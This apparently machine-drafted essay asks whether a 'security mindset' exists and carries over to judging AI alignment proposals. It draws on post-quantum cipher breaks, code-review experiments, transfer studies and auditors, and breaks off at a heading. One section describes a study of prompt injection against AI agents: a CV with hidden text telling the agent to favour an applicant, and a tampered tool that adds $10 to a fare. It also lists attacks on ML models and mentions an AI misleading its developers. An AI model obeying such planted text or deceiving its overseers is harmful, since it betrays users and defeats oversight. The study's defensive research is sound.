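SIKE is a method of agreeing on a secret key. It is based on SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011, and it was broken 11 years later. In SIDH, two people, Alice and Bob, each take a secret route from the same starting curve to a new one and publish the curve they reach. To arrive at a shared destination, each also has to publish where their route sent a few marked points.

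Those extra points had worried cryptographers for years. Seven cryptographers had used them to attack "unbalanced" versions of the scheme, in which one person's route is much longer than the other's. Castryck and Decru listed this work among the earlier attacks in their conference slides. SIKE did not use unbalanced versions, and on 5 July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round of study.

On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, used the points to recover the whole route. One of the main ingredients of their attack was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before the cipher existed. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, who had been one of the seven, found a similar attack independently of Castryck and Decru.

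The same day, a user called Doge Protocol passed the news to NIST's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). The code broke the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes on a single processor core, and a later version of the code took ten. Two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland told his audience in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) that this was "not a theoretical attack". He offered to show them the code solving a puzzle for which Microsoft had promised $50,000. The code solved it in less than five minutes.

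Some of the flaws that experts missed early on were easy ones. In 2020, attacks that Bernstein calls simple broke two of the designs in his list, BIG QUAKE and Round2. Both designs needed several independent random-looking functions, but their designers had made them all from one function without properly separating them. An attacker could recover the key in about the time the rightful owner needs to decrypt a message. The flaw had been in public documents for two years.

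### Chen's quantum attack

Cryptographers also raised false alarms. Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, released on 10 April 2024, presented a fast quantum algorithm for a version of "learning with errors". In that problem, an attacker sees many linear equations, each slightly wrong, and has to recover the secret numbers behind them. It is closely related to finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main choices depended on lattices.

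In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems eprint.iacr.org/2024/555*, D P (2024) asked NIST's mailing list the same day whether the algorithm was valid. In *That IACR preprint*, Aaronson (2024) thought the algorithm would be an extremely big deal if correct, although it did not quite break the main lattice ciphers.

Nobody could run the algorithm, since no quantum computer is large enough, so people had to check the argument by reading it. Shmueli (2024) claimed on 16 April, in *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, to have found an error, but he withdrew the note three days later. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step. Chen thanked them, said he did not know how to fix it, and gave up the claim, ending an alarm that had lasted eight days.

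Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, had advised suspicion of any quantum algorithm that nobody could test. He also said he was "not surprised at all", because cryptographers had not analysed lattices enough to be confident in them. His general worry may have been sound, but it fitted a false claim as well as it would have fitted a true one.

By Bernstein's account, NIST itself raised a false alarm during the first round when it announced an attack on the signature scheme pqNTRUsign and then admitted that it had no "concrete attack". By then another researcher had included the scheme in a list of broken submissions, marked as vulnerable.

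In each of these cases the argument ended when someone produced a thing that other people could check. For SIKE it was code, for Chen's paper it was a particular step, and for some of the weaker submissions it was an estimate of the attacker's costs. NIST's own standing was not enough to make its claim about pqNTRUsign stick. (Whether critics of AI systems that nobody has built can fairly be held to such a standard is a separate argument.)

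### The candidates in 2026

NIST published its first three standards in 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. It has also selected FN-DSA, another signature scheme, and HQC, a backup for ML-KEM. All five descend from the original 69 submissions, and nobody has broken any of them at the sizes NIST chose. Several rounds of attack therefore produced better results than NIST's early selection, although Rainbow was one step away from becoming a standard.

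NIST started a further contest in 2022 to get more variety in signatures. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), nine designs were left in May 2026, with about two more years of review ahead. They included UOV, the older and simpler scheme to which Rainbow had added layers, and HAWK, the only one of the nine that used lattices.

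HAWK was out of the competition by the end of July. The AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had improved the best attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that the model worked semi-autonomously for around 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. In the same article, the cryptographer Matthew Green said the model had combined existing methods that researchers had never connected.

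The attack roughly halved the "block size", the size of the pieces an attacker must solve to find the key. The work grows exponentially with that size, so halving it reduces a job of 2^128 steps to about 2^64. The Hacker News (2026) initially found no independent reproduction, but later that day, 29 July, the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the design. They could have doubled the key size instead, but that would have made HAWK less efficient than its rivals.

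China is also running a competition. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NGCC Round 1* that in September 2026 an AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second. Bernstein would have counted only the five broken designs, since a programmer can fix a bug in the code without changing the cipher.

A harder case came in November, when Anthropic released a quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers assessed it, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the computation it would need at the sizes in actual use as "galactic". Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short. Older attacks need much less computation and are already far out of reach. But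 if someone scaled the standards up in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The attack does not threaten the real standards now, but the panel expected improvements to it and could not say whether these ever would.

The new attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes these lattices efficient. Rainbow's layers and SIDH's published points were also additions that the designers needed for speed or to make the scheme work. A critic with Coral's dislike of unnecessary assumptions would have been uneasy about all three. She would have been right about Rainbow and SIDH, but the same unease would have led her to reject ML-KEM, which has not been broken.

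### Who found the flaws

In a memo to amateur cipher designers, published in his monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone can easily design a cipher that he himself cannot break. It is hard to design one that nobody else can break after years of trying. Good cryptographers have no time to study every new design, so they look at ciphers by people whose own failure to break them is evidence of strength. Schneier advised amateurs who want that attention to first break other people's ciphers and publish the results.

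The competition showed that this applies to professionals as well, because two teams of them each missed a flaw in their own design. Beullens was one of the designers of LUOV, another signature scheme. Ding and Bo-Yin Yang, both on the Rainbow team, worked with two colleagues on an attack that forged a LUOV signature in under 210 minutes. Beullens then broke Rainbow.

The record also gives some support to the idea that a few people are unusually good at breaking designs. Six people (Beullens, Lorenz Panny, Jean-Pierre Tillich, Philippe Gaborit, Tanja Lange and Bernstein himself) helped break 14 of the 21 designs that Bernstein lists as broken in the first round. Several of them worked together, and they may have put in more hours or picked easier targets, but 14 of 21 is a large share for a contest open to anyone.

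Yet Rainbow and SIKE continued to survive while the same people were around. Panny was one of the seven who attacked the unbalanced versions of SIDH, but he did not find the attack that broke SIDH itself. Wouter Castryck, who did find it, had helped break another submission four years earlier. So it makes sense to look when a proven breaker points to a flaw, but a design may still be unsound if they find nothing.

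We can't learn from the record how often such people suspect a sound design, because cryptographers rarely publish failed attacks. Experimenters can plant flaws and count the misses and false alarms, but nobody did that for NIST. CIRG asked AI companies to start reporting what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. If human cryptanalysts had done the same since 2017, we could say how far to trust one who suspects a cipher is weak but has no attack.

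## Experiments on who finds flaws in software

Unlike the cipher competition, some software experiments have many people review the same code, whose flaws the experimenters already know. If a few people have a gift for seeing flaws, they should do better than the others on one piece of code and again on the next.

### Thirty reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

In a study published in 2013, computer scientists hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for other input, such as a name. None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities.

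*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) reports that education made no difference to how many vulnerabilities a reviewer found, and that reviewers who had spent longer in security tended to find fewer. This counts against the idea that the skill grows with practice. But with only 30 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The study also covered a single application, and the experienced security workers who take on such a job may not be typical of their profession.

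The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. A reviewer can find many vulnerabilities by being good at telling flawed code from sound code, or by being quick to call code flawed. Suppose a cautious reviewer lists four suspicions and is right about two, while an eager one lists twelve and is right about four. The eager reviewer has found twice as many vulnerabilities, but only a third of her suspicions are correct, compared with half of the cautious reviewer's. Someone who sees only the successes, as we do with published attacks on ciphers, will think the eager reviewer is more gifted. A critic who has called dozens of alignment proposals fatally flawed, and been right about several, could gain a reputation for skill in the same way.

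### A famous flaw and an obscure one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether people spot a flaw more easily if they have read about it. They recruited 146 people through programming forums and social media. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. They asked each person to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, and did not mention security.

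Each reviewer got one of two versions of the program at random. One version put the employee number a user typed straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection. An attacker can type text that makes the query's condition always true, so that the query no longer selects a single employee. The other version accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. In both versions, the programmer's mistake was to trust the user's input. But textbooks and a well-known web comic explain SQL injection, while the negative-number flaw has no example as famous.

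After the first review, the experimenters told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had not found it look again.

| Flaw in the code | Reviewers | Found it unprompted | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, developers were about three times as likely to detect the SQL injection. The paper's figure of seven times is the ratio of the odds.

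Even a threefold gap is large for two flaws with the same cause, and it supports the side of the engineers who objected to Schneier's essay, since programmers learn about SQL injection in their trade. If a general habit of asking how a user could abuse the program were widespread, reviewers should have found both flaws about equally often. One person who found the SQL injection called it a "school example". The people who found the unchecked quantity mostly credited their review practices, and one reported always considering a function's inputs, especially those from users. These 14 reviewers are the experiment's best candidates for having Schneier's mindset, but they described a rule that anyone could write on a checklist.

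After the warning, almost half of the people who had missed the famous flaw found it, and many explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security. One had been "looking mainly for good programming practices". So a reviewer may know how to find a flaw and still not look for it. Schneier and Yudkowsky both care about whether people look without being asked, and these reviewers failed on that measure. But someone judging an alignment proposal already knows that it may contain a flaw, so what people can find after a warning matters more for that purpose. Most people who had missed the unchecked quantity still couldn't find it after the warning.

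The warning's exact effect is hard to judge because the experiment had no group that looked again without one. The experimenters had also put an ordinary bug in both versions. Seventy people missed it in the first review and none of them reported it in the second, so rereading alone probably achieved little, although the warning may have made people ignore anything unrelated to security. Some of the 45 people who never found the unchecked quantity may not have looked again, because the second review was optional for anyone who believed they had already found the vulnerability. Several had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

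In Braz and colleagues' main analysis, success in the first review was predicted by which flaw reviewers had to find, how actively they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code, and how often they reviewed code. Years of professional programming did not predict success. Neither did security courses, although people who had taken one did better on the SQL injection in a separate test. Reviewers who spotted the ordinary bug were not significantly more likely to spot the vulnerability. Schneier would expect this if finding bugs and finding security holes are different talents, but an experiment of this size could have missed a weak link.

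A bigger obstacle to using the experiment as evidence for a gift is that each person saw only one vulnerability. We can't tell whether about a fifth of developers reliably notice flaws like the unchecked quantity or whether every developer has about a one in five chance of noticing any such flaw. The experimenters would have to test each person on several flaws to see whether the same people kept succeeding.

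### Judging how bad a flaw is

Allodi and colleagues gave each participant 30 flaws, but told them where the flaws were and asked them to rate how serious each one was. This task is closer to the judgement that the student at the Toyota service centre made about the dealership's lax policy.

The 73 participants were 35 computer-science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals. The professionals who answered a questionnaire had a median of six years in the field. Everyone attended the same short seminar on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate vulnerabilities, and then had 90 minutes to rate 30 of them from brief written descriptions. They answered seven questions about each, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the attack needs a user to do something, and how much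 private information it exposes. Allodi and colleagues compared the answers with those of the expert group that maintains CVSS.

On most of the questions, the odds of a mistake were roughly 30% to 60% lower for people with security knowledge than for the untrained students. But the professionals were clearly better than the security students on only one of the seven questions, whether the attack needs a user's involvement. They got it wrong 28% of the time, compared with 45% for both groups of students. Allodi and colleagues suggest that professionals lose their advantage when a task is new to them and they can't fall back on familiar solutions. None of these participants had used this version of the system before.

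Among the 13 professionals who completed the questionnaire, each extra year of experience was associated with about 14% lower odds of a mistake on the question about user involvement and 20% lower odds on the question about what access the attacker needs beforehand. Professionals who reported knowing more about attack techniques did better on two other questions, about how remotely an attacker can work and how complicated the attack is. With only 13 people these figures are rough, but they suggest that skill in security consists of separate abilities, and that someone can be strong in one and ordinary in another. Allodi and colleagues conclude that "security professional with x years of experience" may be too coarse a description to match a person to a task.

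Each participant rated 30 vulnerabilities, and some people were more accurate throughout, even after allowing for their training. This is the best evidence in these experiments that individuals differ in a stable way, but the differences were modest. On five of the seven questions, accuracy varied more from one vulnerability to another than from one person to another. On the question about user involvement, for example, the variance was 1.42 between vulnerabilities and 0.19 between people.

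The comparison has some weaknesses. The two groups of students came from different universities, in Milan and Trento, so they may have differed in more than their security training. The professionals had signed up for a course on the scoring system, which may have attracted people who felt they needed training. The "right" answers were an expert committee's ratings, so the experiment measured agreement with the committee but could not show whether anyone was right about the harm a vulnerability would do.

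### How professionals describe themselves

None of these experimenters set out to measure a "security mindset" by that name. Schoenmakers and colleagues studied it directly, in the interviews mentioned earlier, but did not test anyone. They gave cybersecurity professionals a minimal description of the mindset, drawn from earlier writing, and interviewed 21 who strongly identified with it.

They concluded from the interviews that the mindset has three connected parts. People with it monitor their surroundings for anything odd, investigate the oddities to see whether they reveal a real flaw, and evaluate how much the flaw matters in its wider setting. Schneier had left evaluation out, but the professionals saw it as part of the mindset. By this description, someone who only raises suspicions has just one of the three parts.

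Schoenmakers and colleagues also found that the three parts of the mindset develop in different ways, so some parts could be innate and others learned. A person might have been suspicious since childhood but learned on the job which suspicions were worth pursuing.

The participants mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also said it strained their mental health, caused tension at work and harmed their personal relationships. Earlier writers had not mentioned these drawbacks. The reports are believable, and they suggest one reason a person might have the ability and not use it. A developer who always asks how a colleague's design could fail may make herself unwelcome even when she is right.

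Everyone in the study already believed they had the mindset, and there was no comparison group of, say, auditors or surgeons, who might have described their work in much the same terms. Nobody checked whether the 21 participants found more flaws than their colleagues. So the interviews are useful evidence of what professionals mean by the phrase, and they could help someone design a test, but they can't show that people who claim the mindset perform better.

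Another set of interviews deals with how such people acquire their skills. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) spoke to 12 men, mostly in Central Europe, who break into clients' systems for a living to find the weaknesses before criminals do. All had worked in IT security for at least four years, and the average was nine. Nine had finished a bachelor's degree in computing or a related field and gone on to study for a master's. They were fascinated by the subject and took extra classes in their own time, so talent is as hard to separate from training here as it was with Percival's mathematics students.

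Many had also practised in "capture the flag" contests, in which players exploit a weakness the organisers have planted. They said that what they learned in the contests helped at work, and vice versa. The contests give quick, clear feedback, since the player either gets in or does not. But specialists in industrial control systems found them shallow, which again suggests that skill in one branch of security is only partly useful in another.

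The interviews give mixed evidence on whether the skill is tacit. Two interviewees described testing a single application as so structured that it was "catalog-based", like working through a list of known kinds of attack. But Happe and Cito cite earlier research which found that only one published method for such tests was in wide use, and that testers ignored its advice to work in a structured way. Happe and Cito think this may point to a gap between how testers work and what the manuals recommend. The testers may know things that the manuals leave out, or they may just find the manuals tedious.

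### Users deceived by AI agents

Unlike the interviews, a study from February 2026 seems to link the security mindset to success at a task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for its user) is working against them because an attacker has tampered with it. They say that a "pre-existing" security mindset set resistant users apart, and that this mindset is distinct from technical knowledge.

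Each of 303 people recruited online did three tasks out of nine. In one task, the user asked an agent to pick the best job candidate, and one applicant's CV contained hidden text telling the agent to favour him. In another, an attacker had rewritten the description of a travel tool so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work. With only the notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual and 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. The interrupting alert worked best, with 25% noticing something.

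At the weakest warning level, only about a third of the people who sensed that something was wrong could say what it was. The rest may have correctly suspected the attack or noticed a harmless quirk in the agent's answer. The study can't separate these cases because every task contained an attack. When asked whether they had noticed anything questionable, users could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing. Someone who was vaguely suspicious of every AI system would therefore have scored very well. A fair test would include some tasks in which the agent was honest, so that such a person would also raise false alarms.

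Li and colleagues used "security mindset" as a name for the differences they found between the 85 people who noticed something and the 218 who did not. They did not measure a security mindset beforehand. Their opening survey asked people how much they trusted AI systems, how often they double-checked the results, how confident they were of spotting problems, and whether they had heard of or experienced problems before.

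The differences were small. On a five-point scale, the people who noticed something started with an average trust of 3.68, and the others with 3.96. Those who noticed something also said they double-checked slightly more often (4.31 against 4.06). But in a separate analysis in the same paper, people with high and low initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate (8.3% and 8.2%). The rates were also almost the same for people who checked often and people who checked rarely. Li and colleagues say that initial trust, vigilance and confidence had no predictive value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people noticed attacks because of a mindset they already had.

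Their other evidence for the mindset comes from questions they asked after the tasks. Users who said they relied mainly on "personal judgment" noticed an attack 19.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for all users, which implies about 11% for those who gave a different answer. But noticing the attack may have caused the answer, because a user who has just spotted something strange in an agent's work has good reason to say she relied on her own judgment. The strongest predictor has the same problem. Users who said the agent's output did not match their expectations were about three and a half times as likely to report something unusual, but the two statements mean nearly the same thing.

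The claim about technical knowledge has somewhat better support. Among users who saw only the opening notice, 6.8% of those with advanced technical expertise noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. People with a master's or doctorate also did worse than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%). Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's work and assume it is honest. However, they steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the specialist tasks, so the groups did not face quite the same attacks. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many people saw each kind of warning, about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so its smaller differences may be unreliable.

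Having already heard of or experienced problems with AI systems, which the opening survey asked about, did predict success in both analyses. Among the people who noticed something, 81% had come across such problems, compared with 65% of the others. In the separate analysis, people who had or might have come across them noticed attacks 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those who had not. The effect is modest, and explaining it doesn't require a special way of thinking, since people who know that these systems go wrong have a reason to check them.

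## Studies of whether adversarial thinking carries over to other fields

Even if some people are reliably good at breaking ciphers or reviewing code, the skill may not help them judge a plan for safe AI. Psychologists call using a skill outside the field where it was learned "transfer", and they have argued for more than a century about how often it happens, mostly with schoolchildren in mind.

### How far alignment is from computer security

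Near transfer occurs between closely related fields, and far transfer between loosely related ones. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or Chinese (far).

Many cases are harder to place. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, therefore proposed nine dimensions along which transfer can be near or far. Three of them describe what the person carries over: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether one hopes for more speed, more accuracy or a better approach, and how much the person has to remember without a prompt. The other six describe the setting. Here is how they might apply to a security professional who starts judging alignment proposals:

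| Dimension | In computer security | In judging alignment proposals | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Code, networks, ciphers | Machine learning, and theories about systems nobody has built | Far |
| Physical context | A desk and a computer | The same | Near |
| Time | Learned over a career | Used months or years later | Middling |
| Purpose | Getting into a system, or approving a product | Deciding whether a research plan could work | Middling |
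| Social context | Small teams, with real opponents | Individual reading and public argument | Middling |
| Medium | Mostly running and testing code | Mostly reading prose | Far for testers, nearer for people who check proofs |

Judging AI alignment proposals is far from security work in subject matter and moderately far in most other respects. The distance is probably smaller for a cryptographer who reads security proofs than for a penetration tester, because the cryptographer already looks for weak points in written arguments.

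A person who agrees to judge an alignment proposal already knows to look for flaws, so the task demands little of memory. But according to *A Special Issue Introduction*, a survey of what cognitive psychology offers teachers, far transfer is hard because the learner has to extract a principle from one setting and recognise that it matters in another that looks quite different. A critic who remembers to question the assumptions also has to know enough machine learning to see what a proposal assumes.

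### Chess, music and memory exercises

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability, which may be because chess trains the mind. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pools experiments in which children and young adolescents had lessons in chess or music, or did exercises meant to improve working memory, the ability to hold information briefly while using it. The experimenters compared these children's schoolwork and cognitive test scores with those of other children.

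Chess lessons looked promising at first. They raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations, which would put the average child who had lessons ahead of about 63% of those who had none. But in many of the experiments, the other children got no special activity. A child may do better on a test just because she has an exciting new activity and knows that adults expect her to improve. Better experiments have an "active" control group, which gets a different activity.

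| Training | All experiments | Against children who did nothing extra | Against children with another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, effect on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, effect on other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The effects of music and memory training on unrelated skills almost disappeared in the better experiments. Children who practised one memory task still got better at other memory tasks, whichever group the experimenters compared them with.

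Gobet and Sala later pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering nearly 22,000 people of all ages and adding video games and exercise games to the list. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only the experiments with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They concluded that "far-transfer effects do not exist."

Other psychologists disagree about music. In *Near and far transfer*, they reanalysed data from a 2020 paper by Sala and Gobet and found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.234. They objected that the original analysis had left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the active control groups. Whether music training appears to transfer therefore depends partly on which abilities count as close to music.

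Two decades earlier, Barnett and Ceci had objected to any single figure for far transfer, because experiments differ on so many dimensions that averaging them compares "apples and oranges". They thought the evidence for transfer was substantial under some conditions, but that nobody had tested the conditions that mattered for many important questions. Gobet and Sala answer the objection well for brain training, because they checked whether the programmes differed in far transfer by more than chance would produce and found that they didn't.

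But those programmes tried to raise general abilities such as intelligence, often with fairly short courses. A career in computer security lasts for years, and security has more in common with alignment than chess has with arithmetic. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two activities share, and Sala and Gobet think the evidence supports this. On that theory, someone who has learned to find unstated assumptions in security arguments should have some advantage in judging alignment proposals, though a smaller one than in security.

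How much less depends on what her skill consists of. Chess masters rely heavily on tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces that they have learned to recognise, and these are of no use off the board. Some cipher-breaking looks similar. Beullens had helped design a close relative of Rainbow before he broke it, and Castryck and Decru needed Kani's theorem to break SIKE. A general habit of suspicion would not have supplied either. (Percival's claim that mathematics departments teach the security mindset also assumes a good deal of transfer.)

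Yudkowsky could accept a lack of transfer, because his character Coral treats deep security as a talent that some people have and others lack. If the talent comes before the training, the same people could do well in security and alignment even if no skill carries over between them. Sala and Gobet give this kind of explanation for chess, arguing that clever people are more likely to take it up and excel at it.

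In that case an outsider could treat success in security as a sign of the talent, though possibly a weak one. Suppose the test scores of chess players and non-players follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen player would then outscore a randomly chosen non-player only about 64% of the time. Nobody has a comparable figure for security professionals judging alignment proposals, and it could be higher. Anyone who picks a judge for her record in security is relying on that unknown figure.

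### Teaching students to think like an attacker

Teachers of computer security want their students to learn adversarial thinking, which means reasoning from the position of an opponent who wants the system to fail. But they have had trouble saying what that involves. Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, noted that the usual definition, "the ability to think like a hacker", makes it hard to decide what students should be able to do by the end of a course. Hamman proposed a fuller definition, based on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory that intelligence has analytical, creative and practical sides. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, which follows this work, divides adversarial thinking into technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning.

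Strategic reasoning is the easiest of the three to teach and test. It involves working out what an opponent will do while the opponent tries to work out what you will do. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gates. A careless guard watches the main gate, so a thief who expects this goes to the side gate. A better guard expects that thief and watches the side gate, and so on. *Improving the Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Behavioral Game Theory*, Hamman's 2016 dissertation, used this kind of layered reasoning to decide where a defender should put limited resources, and an experiment with human subjects supported the method.

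In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (2017), Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues tested students before and after two hours of instruction in basic game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction. They found a statistically significant improvement in the students' ability to anticipate other people's strategic actions.

This gain was measured, which makes it better evidence than most on teaching the mindset. It is still near transfer, because the students learned to reason about opponents' choices and were then tested on anticipating choices. Students can also do better on a second test because they have taken the first, so a before-and-after comparison would need a similar class without the lessons to show how much the lessons added.

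It is also doubtful whether game theory trains what Schneier had in mind. A standard game lists the moves open to each player, but Schneier's joke about the ant farm depends on a move its makers had never considered, mailing ants to a stranger. Spotting such moves belongs with the textbook's "unconventional perspectives", which its chapter on adversarial thinking covers only in places. The rest of the chapter teaches strategy. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that part of adversarial thinking is teachable, but it leaves open whether anyone can teach the part that alignment writers call rare.

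Others have looked at students' work. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat*, scored the threat models (written analyses of how an attacker might harm a system) that software-engineering students at Purdue University produced in three different terms. All of the classes learned STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat:

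- pretending to be someone else;
- tampering with data;
- denying that one did something;
- exposing information;
- knocking a service out;
- gaining powers one should not have.

Students usually apply the STRIDE checklist to each component in turn, so they can miss dangers that arise only when components interact. In autumn 2023 the class also had a lecture on systems thinking, which considers how the parts of a system affect one another. Students in that class found threats both to individual components and to the system as a whole, while those who had learned only STRIDE mostly found threats to individual components. Felten's donotreply.com leak was a threat to a whole system, since no single component caused it.

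The scores measure what students did, and students improved at something a security expert would care about. But that term the teacher also gave the class software that suggested threats automatically. The assignment asked for more detailed reasons, so some students may have written down thoughts that earlier classes had left out. Students could also use language models, which the class of 2021 can hardly have done to the same extent. The lecture may well have helped, but the comparison can't show by how much.

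Much of the remaining evidence is opinion. At Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, students learn about attack and defence by building games in which other people break into a simulated network or secure a service. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2018) describes one term in which 18 students made ten games. Visitors to an open day played them 41 times, alone or in small groups, and rated the educational value high or huge on 32 of those occasions. The students said they had come to understand their topics deeply. These responses are encouraging, but nobody tested whether the students had become better at finding flaws.

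One detail of that course bears on how well students foresee what other people will do. Each team estimated how long its game would take, and ten members of the university's security team tried the games out. Four reported that the estimate was right to within ten minutes. The other six needed about 20 minutes longer than estimated, although the estimates averaged only half an hour. Teams that presented their plans early also discovered that their chosen vulnerability worked differently than they had thought, and they lost a week. They found this out because they had to build something and explain it to others, which revealed a misunderstanding that a student's own report of deep understanding would not have.

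*Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* argues that foreign-language classes could become a "training ground" in the security mindset for millions of American students. Such classes could include exercises about security, but the article also suggests that features of language itself could introduce students to security thinking. That would be far transfer, and Sala and Gobet write that schools should not expect, for example, that learning Latin will improve students' mathematical logic.

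### Security workers who build machine-learning systems

If a security background made people think adversarially about everything, it should show when they build AI systems. An attacker can trick a machine-learning model by slightly altering its input (evasion), corrupt its training data (poisoning), work out whether a particular person's record was in that data (membership inference), or copy the model by querying it many times (model stealing). These attacks are closer to ordinary computer security than alignment is, so a security mindset should carry over to them before it carries over to alignment.

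For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They asked each person to draw the system they were working on and show where it might be attacked. Four of the 15 worked in cybersecurity.

Those four varied as much as the 11 who worked elsewhere. One of the four knew the standard attacks well and had designed his system with them in mind, while another could not imagine how evasion would work in real life. Of the 11, one had avoided letting a system generate text freely because users might abuse it, and another said his team did not really protect the machine-learning part.

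The sample is too small to show that a security background makes no difference. Even if all four security workers had been alert to these attacks, compared with only four of the other 11, the gap would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Two of the four also worked for the same company. Bieringer and colleagues say that the sample can't support general statements about people's fields of work. Still, one clear exception in the interviews is enough to make it doubtful that a career in security always brings the habit with it.

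What people claimed to know was also a poor guide to what they understood. One person who reported extensive study of attacks on machine learning said poisoning might apply to neural networks, though it can affect many kinds of model. Another, who reported no security training, correctly explained how to steal his company's model by sending it 100,000 images, collecting the answers and training a copy on them.

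Seven of the 15 doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability to bother with their systems. One, who worked in medicine, wondered what anyone could achieve by fooling the model. Felten had warned against exactly this reaction to failures that look harmless. But the seven may have been right about their own companies, since Bieringer and colleagues heard only about crude, semi-automated fraud. When people were asked about attacks on the model, they also tended to drift to passwords, keys and servers. Ordinary security knowledge can evidently lead someone to look for the familiar kind of danger in an unfamiliar system. (Security researchers who specialise in attacking machine-learning models, and have broken many published defences, are a different group.)

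### Auditors who meet fraud rarely

Auditors check accounts that somebody may have falsified, but most accounts are honest, so an auditor may meet few serious frauds in a career. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) gave 24 partners in international accounting firms four cases based on real companies. The auditors did not know that all four companies had committed fraud. Many missed the manipulation, but a few caught it consistently.

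Johnson and colleagues thought the successful auditors had relied on what they had learned about deception in everyday life. When these auditors found an inconsistency in the accounts, they asked what the managers might want a reader to believe and what the managers could have done to create that impression. This is a good description of adversarial thinking, and if the explanation is right, it is also a case of far transfer, from ordinary dealings with people to company accounts.

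The explanation is incomplete, though, because everybody has dealt with liars but only a few of the auditors caught the frauds. The auditors also knew accounting thoroughly, and they could not have spotted an odd figure without knowing what it should have looked like. So this is evidence that an adversarial habit helps people who already know the field.

Each auditor judged four cases, so the experiment gives better evidence about lasting differences between people than one in which each reviewer sees a single flaw. Luck is still a possible explanation. If every auditor had an even chance of catching each fraud, one or two of the 24 would catch all four, but if the chance was one in three, probably none would. Like Li and colleagues' study of AI agents, the experiment included no honest cases, so it could not measure false alarms.

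For alignment, the auditors' method seems most useful against an AI system that deliberately misleads its developers, because one can ask what the system wants them to believe. It helps less with a system like Schmidhuber's imagined compressor, which isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

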